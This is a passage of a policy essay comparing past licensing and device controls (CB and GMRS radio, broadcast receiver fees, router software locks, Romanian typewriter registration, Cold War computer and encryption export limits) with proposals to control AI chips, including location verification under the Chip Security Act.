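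In *Personal Radio Service Reform* (2017), the FCC found that the "vast majority" of people using these combination radios had no GMRS licence, but it gave no count. It blamed much of the problem on mass marketing to customers who did not know about or understand the requirement, according to *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB* (2017) from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association for amateur radio.

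The FCC changed the rules to fit what people were already doing. It raised the power limit on some Family Radio channels from half a watt to two watts and opened more channels to the service. Most combination radios of up to two watts then counted as Family Radio sets, so their owners no longer needed a licence. ARRL quotes the FCC's explanation that many such radios had been operating below two watts with "no significant complaints about interference or other problems". The FCC also stopped approving new radios that combined the two services.

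The FCC proposed ending the GMRS licence altogether in *Review of Personal Radio Services Rules* (2010), but most people who commented on the licence wanted to keep it. Some feared that without it users would become less considerate about sharing channels. Others valued the higher power available to licensed users. The FCC kept the licence for these more powerful systems and doubled its term to ten years.

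GMRS also provides some evidence that price matters. The number of licences surged after the fee fell to $35 in 2022, according to *How Rule Changes and a Lower Fee Supercharged the GMRS* (2025), by Buy Two Way Radios. The company sells GMRS radios, and it estimated some of the numbers because the FCC publishes no official year-end count. The lower fee plausibly contributed to the surge, but so could other things, such as the growing network of relay stations that let users talk over longer distances.

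### Why amateurs kept their exams

The 1982 act that let the FCC stop licensing CB users also helped it keep licensing amateurs, by allowing experienced amateurs to prepare and give the exams without pay. An examiner normally had to hold a higher class of licence than the candidate was seeking. To avoid conflicts of interest, people who worked for makers of amateur radio equipment or publishers of study guides could not give exams. In 1983 Congress let the volunteers recover up to $4 per candidate in expenses.

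Amateurs have to pass an exam partly because they may build their own stations. The FCC cannot count on a manufacturer to build the legal limits into a transmitter assembled at home, so it checks that the operator understands them. Amateurs can also transmit at up to 1,500 watts, compared with the four allowed in the Hays case, and can reach other countries. Under international radio regulations, governments are also expected to verify that amateurs are qualified.

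Amateurs wanted to keep the licensing requirement. In *"RFI Bill" Becomes Law*, published in ARRL's magazine, Clift (1982) told readers worried about "unqualified people becoming licensed" that the new act would help to keep standards high. An amateur licence gives its holder frequencies and freedoms that other people do not have, so somebody who had studied for one had more to lose than a CB user whose application had taken two minutes to process. The FCC revoked 282 CB licences from 1972 to 1974, but a CB radio worked just as well without a licence.

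The 1982 act also let the FCC recruit volunteers to listen for violations on both amateur and CB frequencies. They could report violations and send advisory notices, but could not impose penalties. Amateurs identify themselves by call sign and have a licence they want to keep, so they may heed a notice from another amateur. A CB user known only by a nickname would probably have had less reason to.

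An exam is useful only if the regulator keeps it up to date and takes it seriously. *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (Quello, 1984) discussed the separate licences for radio technicians, which the FCC was then reconsidering. Quello thought licensing could save the agency money by ensuring basic competence, which would leave it fewer problems to track down later. But he believed the FCC's programme had been inadequate for years because the agency had been unwilling to spend enough on preparing the tests. Amateur radio partly avoided this problem by having its own members do the work.

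### Licences to listen

Some governments also required a licence to receive broadcasts, mainly to pay for the programmes. Britain introduced one in 1922, the year the BBC began broadcasting, and ended the radio-only licence in February 1971. By then, most households paid for a television licence, which also covered radio. India abolished its receiver licences in the mid-1980s.

A receiver is much harder to find than a transmitter because it does not need to send out a signal. Its circuits may leak a faint one, and British inspectors used special vans to look for such signals from television sets. The British authorities have relied heavily on a list of addresses, writing to those without a television licence and sending inspectors to some of them, though the occupants may not answer the door.

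The British television licence now applies more to an activity than to a device. A household needs one to watch or record live television on any equipment, including a laptop, or to use the BBC's online service, iPlayer. Owning a laptop does not require a licence, so inspectors have to establish what people do with it, which is harder than checking whether they own a television.

The BBC estimated that about one in eight households that needed a licence in 2024–25 did not have one. It had increased visits to unlicensed homes by half that year, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in November 2025 that this had not raised licence sales or successful prosecutions. The following month the government opened a review of the BBC's charter, which runs until the end of 2027. The review considered advertising and subscriptions as well as changes to the licence fee.

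Germany's public broadcasters already collected a fee from people who owned radios or televisions, and in January 2007 they extended it to computers that could connect to the internet. The charge was €5.52 a month, the same as for a radio. People who already paid for a radio or television at home generally did not have to pay again for a computer there.

Some computer owners went to court, arguing that they used their machines for work or study and not for listening to broadcasts. In October 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against them because the computers could receive broadcasts, regardless of how their owners used them. This meant that broadcasters did not have to prove how anyone used a computer, but it also meant charging people who might never listen to a broadcast on one.

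The broadcasters still had to find out who owned a computer. The court noted this difficulty and said that, to ensure equal treatment, they could keep the charge only if they could enforce it.

Governments would face a similar choice if they licensed people to run AI models on personal computers. They could require a licence from everyone with a capable machine, including many people who never run a model. Or they could require one only from people who run models, but a home computer can run a downloaded model without transmitting anything that identifies it, so an inspector would have to examine the computer or rely on the owner's word.

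In January 2013 Germany replaced its device fee with a levy on every household, initially €17.98 a month, regardless of what equipment people owned. Businesses paid under separate rules. Collectors no longer had to ask people about the radios, televisions or computers in their homes, and could use residents' registers to find those who had not signed up. The change worked for broadcasting because the fee was meant to raise money. A household levy could not replace a licence meant to prevent dangerous uses of a computer, because paying it would not change what anyone was allowed to do.

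## Can rules built into devices replace licences for people?

In May 1985, two years after ending the CB licence, the FCC opened three radio bands to devices that people could use without a licence and for almost any purpose. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth grew out of that decision. Someone who sets up a Wi-Fi router does not need to know the rules on radio power and frequency, because the manufacturer has built them into the router.

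### Unlicensed radio

Part 15 of the FCC's regulations lets people operate certain radio devices without a licence or frequency coordination (FCC, 1996). Such devices go back to the late 1930s, according to *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?* (Marcus Spectrum Solutions, 2010), a blog post by Michael Marcus, who worked on the 1985 decision at the FCC. Rules before 1985 opened particular frequencies for particular applications, in response to requests from industry. The 1985 rules allowed more power and concentrated on preventing interference.

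The FCC's 1985 order, *Amendment of the rules to authorize spread spectrum and other wideband emissions*, covered a technique that had until then been mostly military. A spread-spectrum transmitter spreads its signal over a much wider range of frequencies than the message needs. It can hop between frequencies in a random-looking order or, as FCC text reproduced by Spread Spectrum Scene explains, combine the message with a much faster stream of digits. Little of the power then stays on any one frequency for long, so the signal is less likely to interfere with a neighbour's.

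Instead of requiring a licence, the rules capped output at one watt, a quarter of the limit for CB radio, and limited how tightly an antenna could focus a signal at full power. Most of the duty falls on manufacturers, who must have the devices certified, but users must still tolerate interference from others and stop transmitting if their device causes harmful interference.

Most of the industry opposed the plan, although Hewlett-Packard supported it, according to a presentation published by IEEE 802, the committee behind the Wi-Fi standards. Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History* reports that makers of cordless phones feared the FCC would ignore their own request for more spectrum. The FCC chose bands already used by industrial, scientific and medical equipment, such as microwave ovens, partly because users of other bands did not want the newcomers.

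The FCC made the decision without Wi-Fi in mind. *Wi‐Fi and Bluetooth* (Marcus, 2009) describes it as part of a programme to remove outdated technical rules and let companies try new products, provided they limited interference. The FCC could do this because a laboratory can measure a transmitter's power without knowing what people will use it for. The basic rules lasted until 2002. The FCC's *Report and Order for NII devices* (1997) made another 300 megahertz available to unlicensed devices.

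### Identification built into CB radios

Ten years earlier, in February 1975, the FCC had begun studying whether to require an automatic transmitter identification system, which would make each CB radio send its own code. CB users would have had more reason to defeat this device rule, because enforcement teams could have identified a transmitter even if its owner never gave a call sign.

The FCC described the difficulties in comments that GAO printed. It did not plan to make owners upgrade existing radios, many of whose manufacturers had gone out of business, so it would take six to eight years before most sets had the system. Some users would alter their radios to disable it. Because the code would identify a radio rather than a person, the FCC would also have to register every set and update the record whenever someone sold one. The FCC never required the system in CB radios.

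The FCC did use a simpler device rule against excessive power when, in January 1975, it banned the sale, import and use of amplifiers that worked on CB frequencies. John Hays, the CB user with the 750-watt radio, still obtained at least two.

### Copy protection in televisions and computers

A power limit restricts what a device transmits, but in November 2003 the FCC tried to regulate what a device does with a signal after receiving it. Film and television companies feared that viewers would put digital broadcasts on the internet, so the FCC ordered manufacturers to make digital television receivers that could detect a marker in the signal, called a "broadcast flag", and restrict the redistribution of programmes that carried it. The order also applied to computer cards that received television.

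The FCC required only protection that an ordinary user with generally available tools could not defeat. The rule never took effect. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit struck it down less than two months before manufacturers had to comply, holding that Congress had not given the FCC authority over what receivers do after a transmission is complete.

A bill that Senator Ernest Hollings introduced in March 2002 would have gone much further. It would have banned the sale of almost any digital device, including software, that could copy or play copyrighted works unless it contained government-approved copy protection. Industry would have had a year to agree on a standard before the FCC stepped in. Many technology companies opposed the bill, and it died in committee. Neither scheme came into force, so both are better evidence of the legal and political obstacles than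 of whether the technology would have worked.

### Router software

A Wi-Fi router is a small computer with a radio attached. Its software sets the radio's frequency and power, so an owner who replaces the software may be able to exceed the limits the laboratory checked. This can matter outside the owner's home because some Wi-Fi frequencies are close to those of airport weather radar.

In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers of devices in the 5-gigahertz bands to prevent software changes that would take the radio outside its approved limits. In guidance the following year, its staff asked manufacturers how they would keep out third-party software, and named DD-WRT, a popular free replacement for manufacturers' software. Many users objected because they installed such software to add functions or fix security flaws that the manufacturer had left. In November 2015 the FCC revised the guidance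 to clarify that only the radio settings needed protection.

The cheapest way for a manufacturer to comply, however, was to lock the whole router, and TP-Link did this with some of its models. It then faced a case over a different issue, because some of its routers let American users select another country's settings and transmit above the approved power on certain channels. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case and to work with chip makers and open-source developers so that customers could install other software without breaking the radio limits.

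The settlement offered a compromise between an open computer and a locked one, in which the radio could have a small protected component while the owner controlled the rest. This works if the regulator cares about something the component can measure, such as power, rather than which programs the owner runs.

### Doctorow's argument

The writer Cory Doctorow made a general case against built-in restrictions in a December 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*, and developed it in 2012. His first premise is that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a government dislikes. Computer science supports this premise, because endlessly many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it will behave in a given way.

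Doctorow then argues that a ban on certain programs would in practice mean adding software that watches what the owner runs and blocks some of it. Many owners would delete such software if they could, so it would have to hide from them or resist removal. This would make the computer less secure, because an intruder could use the same hiding place. Some owners would still find a way round the block and tell others how, so the government would have to restrict that information too. The United States had already banned many tools for breaking copy protection in 1998.

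In February 2021 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, tried to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. It launched a card whose software recognised the calculations used to mine Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. The following month Nvidia accidentally released software without the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had fully defeated the limit on later cards.

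Doctorow's first premise is weaker when a device runs only approved programs. An iPhone normally refuses any program without a valid digital signature, so it does not have to work out whether an unfamiliar program is dangerous. Games consoles use similar locks. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that Nintendo could not repair on consoles it had already sold, but most owners never modified theirs. Modifying a console takes effort, and the manufacturer may cut it off from online play. Such locks do work against the owner, which is what Doctorow objected to, but these examples show that a company can sell millions of locked computers and keep most of them locked.

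Whether rules built into devices are enough depends on how much harm a few people can do by bypassing them. If 95 per cent of router owners leave the power settings alone, most of the potential interference never happens. But one person who breaks a film's copy protection can put the film online for everyone. AI chips are somewhere between the two. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, so unlocking a few would achieve little, but a software method that unlocks one might work on every chip of the same type.

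### AI chips that report their location

American export rules depend on where a chip goes, and smugglers have moved many chips to China after a lawful first sale. A location check would test whether a chip was somewhere the rules prohibit. It would not have to recognise any program, so Doctorow's first premise does not apply to it, but it would still act against the owner's wishes if the owner were a smuggler.

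The most discussed method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to make a round trip, so a chip whose reply arrives after t milliseconds can be at most 100 × t kilometres away. A reply to a server in Singapore after 5 milliseconds would place the chip within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

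An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as harder to fake than satellite positioning. It is less precise, because cables rarely follow a straight line and networks add delays, but IAPS thinks it is precise enough for export controls. IAPS also found that its preferred version, which needs only software, looked feasible and fairly cheap. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could put another machine near the server to answer in its place.

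In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who compared these checks with alternatives. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections qualified. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did. This result is strong within the model, but the researchers had to use very uncertain estimates of smuggling. Feldgoise also said that signal-delay checks had serious limitations and that nobody could know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

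### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who later co-sponsored the bill, had planned to go further, with rules to stop chips from starting up if their owners lacked the proper export licence.

The bill is milder. In June 2026 its House sponsor proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, a periodic audit at the customer's site, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all the chips. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. It could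 also record each exported chip's location and user, and the FCC would have needed a similar record for its CB codes. Chips in the United States would be exempt, and Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

Supporters of stricter controls found the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, pointed out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original deadline had been 180 days. Rehman also objected that audits described only as "periodic" might give a smuggler time to move the evidence. This criticism is fair, though Commerce could make the audits unannounced.

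The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By July it was due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version that lawmakers had tabled by 9 December included language from the act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026), but the defence bill was not yet law.

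### Nvidia's position and the objections

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening, according to Carlo Caro's Fortune commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Nvidia already has software that can locate its chips. It announced the tool in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Decoder reports that the software uses signal delay to locate them. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably would not.

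The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's existing software can locate a cooperative customer's chips, which makes the basic claim plausible, but it may not work against someone trying to fake a chip's location.

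The security objection is that any feature that reports a chip's location gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that this could endanger the systems that run on the chips, including those of American allies. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. That overstates the bill, which says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that meaningfully weakens security. Still, a chip can report its location without having a remote off switch, and companies that do not want their machines to answer an outside server might be able to use audits instead.

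Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location reveals too little, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check indeed could not tell these cases apart, but it could detect a chip that someone had moved from Singapore to China, which is the problem the bill addresses.

Limits on what chips can do raise harder problems. Sastry and colleagues' idea of capping how fast chips communicate resembles a radio power limit, since the chip would not need to recognise any program. But the cap would slow down lawful work that needs many chips. The software engineer Alec Muffett objected to this kind of control on principle. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, he compared it to the American encryption controls of the 1990s and predicted laws limiting how much computing power people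 could have at home.

Even a reliable location check would only produce leads for someone to investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS, the agency that enforces the export rules, as extremely short of resources. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by Congress's budget office, put the extra work at the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. If a million exported chips were checked monthly and one in a hundred failed because of a network fault or a repair, there would be 10,000 false alarms a month, or 1,000 for each new employee. Huizenga's text would give companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they had to report a failure, so they would do most of this work.

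## Have governments licensed general-purpose computers before?

A few governments have required people to get permission to keep a machine at home. Romania required it for typewriters, Myanmar for computers that could send data, and Cuba for computers in general. The United States and its allies licensed exports of fast computers but not ownership. American controls on AI chips also apply to exports, so a buyer inside the United States needs no licence to own one.

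### Typewriters in Romania

An inspector cannot tell by examining a typewriter, or a general-purpose computer, what its owner uses it for. The Romanian government tried to address this problem for typewriters by making every typed page traceable.

A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Its stated purpose was to stop people typing anti-communist leaflets. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950) describes an earlier order to register typewriters and copying machines with the militia, as the police were called.

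Typewriter letters wear unevenly and sit slightly out of line, so police with a sample from each machine could try to match a leaflet to its source. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine fiercely hostile to the regime, wrote that owners had to take their machines to the local station, where police "fingerprinted" them, and that "loyal citizens" received permits. Câmpeanu, a Romanian sociologist, smuggled out and anonymously published *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986), which reports that owners also had to bring the machine back every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys.

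The yearly check seems to have been real. Joseph Voyame, the UN's special rapporteur on Romania, also reported it and said it covered photocopiers. His *Question of the Violation of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1989) relied partly on refugees in Hungary because Romania would not cooperate. Shops did not sell typewriters, and registered owners had to explain why they needed one, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). None of these accounts gives the number of unregistered machines or of leaflets that the police traced.

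Romania did have a weaker underground press than other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* links this to typewriter registration and to what it calls the most repressive political police in the bloc. Romanians had to report any contact with a foreigner within 24 hours, and the police tapped telephones and opened letters. Registration may have added little to the effect of this surveillance.

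The controls did not outlast the regime. Revolutionaries overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and the new government began repealing his laws on 27 December (Voyame, 1990, *Report on the human rights situation in Romania*).

### Computers in Myanmar and Cuba

Myanmar's military government passed its Computer Science Development Law in September 1996. Much of the law promotes computing through student courses, prizes and associations for "computer enthusiasts". But under the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the communications ministry could also list types of computer that nobody could import, keep or use without its prior approval. The owner then needed a licence, which came with a fee and conditions. Anyone who kept a listed computer or set up a computer network without approval faced 7 to 15 years in prison.

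The law required the ministry to target mainly computers with fax-modem cards, which could send and receive data over a telephone line. It exempted computers used only for teaching, office work or business. An inspector would therefore have needed to know whether a computer had such a card and what its owner used it for, and either could change quickly.

Prosecutions for merely owning an unapproved computer are hard to find, but the government had enforced similar rules for other equipment. Earlier in 1996 a court sentenced Leo Nichols, a friend of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, to three years in prison for keeping unlicensed fax machines and telephone equipment, and he died in custody that June. After the protests of 2007, the authorities relied heavily on a 2004 electronic communications law to imprison activists. That law punished people for what they sent, so prosecutors did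 not have to show that a computer was of a listed type.

The *ASEAN Ecommerce Review 2013* (2013), from the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, still listed the approval rules for computers and networks among Myanmar's restrictions on the internet. In 2014, foreign telephone companies began selling SIM cards there for about $1.50. A smartphone is a computer that sends and receives data, so the ministry would have had to process millions of applications to apply the ownership rule consistently.

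A 2001 resolution of Cuba's domestic trade ministry barred shops from selling computers, printers and photocopiers to private individuals without the ministry's authorisation. Some Cubans bought parts on the black market and built their own computers. The government ended the ban in 2008, and that May shops began offering desktop computers for nearly $780. The average state wage was about $20 a month, so the price still kept many Cubans from buying one.

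Volunteers in Havana connected their computers through SNET, an unlicensed network of cables and Wi-Fi antennas with tens of thousands of users. The authorities tolerated it for years while its organisers kept politics off it. In July 2019 Cuba began licensing private networks, but it capped their wireless power at 100 milliwatts, a tenth of what the FCC had allowed in 1985. SNET could not cover the city within that limit, and in August its organisers agreed to move it onto the network of the state's computer clubs.

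Romania and Cuba could restrict ownership partly because the state ran the shops and few people already had machines. Their governments, like Myanmar's, also wanted to control speech and were willing to search homes and imprison people to do it. A democracy that licensed home computers would have far more machines to find and, presumably, would not use those methods.

### CoCom

Exporters are easier to license than owners because their goods must pass through customs and they want to keep trading. From 1949, the United States and its allies relied on export licensing to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, working through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and each issued its own export licences. By the 1980s the lists graded computers by performance, so members could allow exports of slow ones fairly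 freely but needed the committee's agreement for fast ones.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Of its 17 members, only the United States also controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The control lists included some strange choices, such as typewriters in the early years. Computers still reached the Soviet Union through smugglers and false paperwork. In the best-known case, which involved computer-controlled machine tools, Norwegian officials recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials recorded them as older models that CoCom did not control. The tools helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

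Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The Soviet Union did remain far behind in computing, but some of Galeev and Sastry's evidence suggests other causes. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding each other. Industrial ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. The Soviet Union allocated computers so badly that it would probably have lagged even if it could have bought them openly.

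CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each member to decide which sales to allow.

### A speed limit that kept rising

Under American rules of the 1990s, officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The speed was theoretical because they calculated it from the machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task.

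In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Africa, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. The tier 3 limits then changed as follows, although some increases took effect months after they were announced.

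| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, while the military limit doubled about every 11 months. Ordinary computers were improving at a similar pace, and the government based the limits on them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the White House justified the 28,000 MTOPS limit with industry forecasts of what the mass market would offer within six months. Manufacturers expected machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the White House set the limit slightly higher.

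When Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer went on sale in the autumn of 1999, it was rated above 2,000 MTOPS, which was still the limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries. Sales to civilian buyers there did not automatically need a licence, but a 1997 law required the exporter to notify the Commerce Department, and a licence became necessary if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days. Anyone in the United States, Western Europe or Japan could buy the computer freely. Apple used the restrictions in a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. The limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, less than five months after the launch.

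If computer speeds double every 18 months, an ordinary office computer will reach a fixed limit T after 1.5 × log₂(T/s) years, where s is its current speed. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The new limit of 28,000 was eight times the midpoint of that range, so an office computer with one processor would reach it after three doublings, or four and a half years.

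Multiplying the limit by ten would add only about five years. A business server may contain several processors, so it reaches the limit sooner. The 26,000-MTOPS machines had eight processors, and at the same rate of improvement their successors would pass 28,000 MTOPS in about two months.

The government raised the limit to 85,000 five months after announcing 28,000. The Register (2001) reported that it did so partly because buyers could get such computers from other countries anyway. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that the administration justified a limit of 190,000 the next year mainly because it expected servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available.

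### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could get around the American limit without waiting for it to rise, because it applied to each computer separately. They could import uncontrolled machines and connect them into a cluster after delivery. In a cluster, software splits a large calculation among many ordinary networked computers and passes results between them.

In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. This was ten times the civilian limit then in force, and two and a half times the limit of August 2000. By simple addition, 20 processors of 3,500 MTOPS each would reach that figure. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. It also described another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had named as a weapons-proliferation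 risk, that was advertising a cluster-based system.

GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored the time spent fetching data from memory. By 1997 experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Commerce's advisers examined three other measures, but none would have dealt with clusters.

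GAO thought the existing limits did not work, but it also criticised the increases of 2000, January 2001 and January 2002, in GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002). It objected that nobody had worked out what the newly available computers would let other countries do. A 1998 study had identified 172 military uses that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the White House report on the August 2000 increase mentioned only 22. GAO wanted the Defense Department to plan for adversaries having this computing power, however they had obtained it. This was a reasonable request, and such planning would have been useful whether or not the controls stayed.

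In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure counts calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision kind common in scientific work, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for the vector processors typical of specialised supercomputers or by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a machine with ordinary processors could perform 2.5 trillion before its exporter needed a licence. That was about 250 times the roughly 10 billion that a desktop processor of the time managed, a gap that would take 12 years to close at the old rate of doubling. But a buyer could still exceed the limit by connecting machines that were each below it. Current American controls partly avoid this problem by applying to individual AI chips.

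### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders of these controls can accept that every limit eventually became obsolete and still argue that the delay was worthwhile. If an adversary gets a computer five years late, its weapons designers have to work without it for those years, and by the time they get it, American designers have a faster one.

But only the delay that the licence adds matters. If a country could already assemble 70,000 MTOPS from parts, refusing to sell it a 40,000-MTOPS computer would not have kept it below 40,000. The refusal might still have caused the country delay and trouble. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. A home-made cluster came without the manufacturer's management software, so its staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters with slow networks also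 perform poorly on problems whose parts constantly depend on each other.

India's experience supports both sides. In the 1980s it wanted an advanced Cray supercomputer, but the US government would approve only a less powerful model, for weather forecasting. India set up its own development centre in 1988 and by 1991 had built the PARAM 8000 with commercially available processors. The refusal probably delayed India by several years, but it also gave it a reason to learn how to build supercomputers from ordinary parts.

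Nobody seems to have measured the delay properly. For the 1998 study, researchers asked American security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and for which purposes, and "received few answers". GAO had recommended that the Defense Department find out, but the department had not done so by the end of 2000.

The case for a useful delay is strongest for the largest supercomputers, because few companies could build them and buyers often needed the manufacturer's help to run them. It is much weaker for limits close to the speed of office machines. In 2000, computer companies expected to make tens of thousands of the new chips and systems a month, and a foreign buyer needed only a few dozen to build a cluster.

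## What did licensing cryptography achieve?

While the United States was limiting exports of fast computers, it required a licence to export encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. A supercomputer has to pass through customs, but a program can be sent abroad over a telephone line and copied there any number of times. The licence requirement helped keep strong encryption out of many mass-market products for several years, but people who were determined to have it could still get it.

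### Why encryption counted as a munition

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone except governments used cryptography, the science of secret codes, according to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). The United States classed it as a munition. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key, and banks and software companies began to need encryption too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

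*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) identified two purposes for the export licence. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not stop in the long run. The other was to learn what companies were developing and to influence it, since anyone exporting a product had to show it to the government first. Inside the United States, people could use or sell encryption of any strength.

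An exporter had to apply to the State Department, which had no deadline for deciding and whose decisions the courts could not review. A licence generally covered a particular foreign recipient and set of uses. The exporter had to write these limits into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them. According to Arthur in The Independent, exporting without a licence carried a maximum prison sentence of 51 months. The department also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but were designed to let users add it.

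Products designed only for banking were an exception and could use encryption of any strength. Another exception, from 1992, let mass-market software with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. To qualify, a company had to encrypt test data with a key supplied by the State Department and send back the result, to show that its program used the approved method. The public keys that two computers used to agree on the 40-bit key were limited to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility.

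### What a 40-bit limit meant

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number. The stronger encryption that American companies sold at home used 128-bit keys, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a message encrypted with the exportable version of the Netscape web browser and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, ran a search on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. He found the key after eight days, having tried slightly more than half of the possibilities. When he announced this in August, he learned that another team had beaten him by two hours. Later that month, volunteers sharing the work over the internet broke a second challenge in less than 32 hours.

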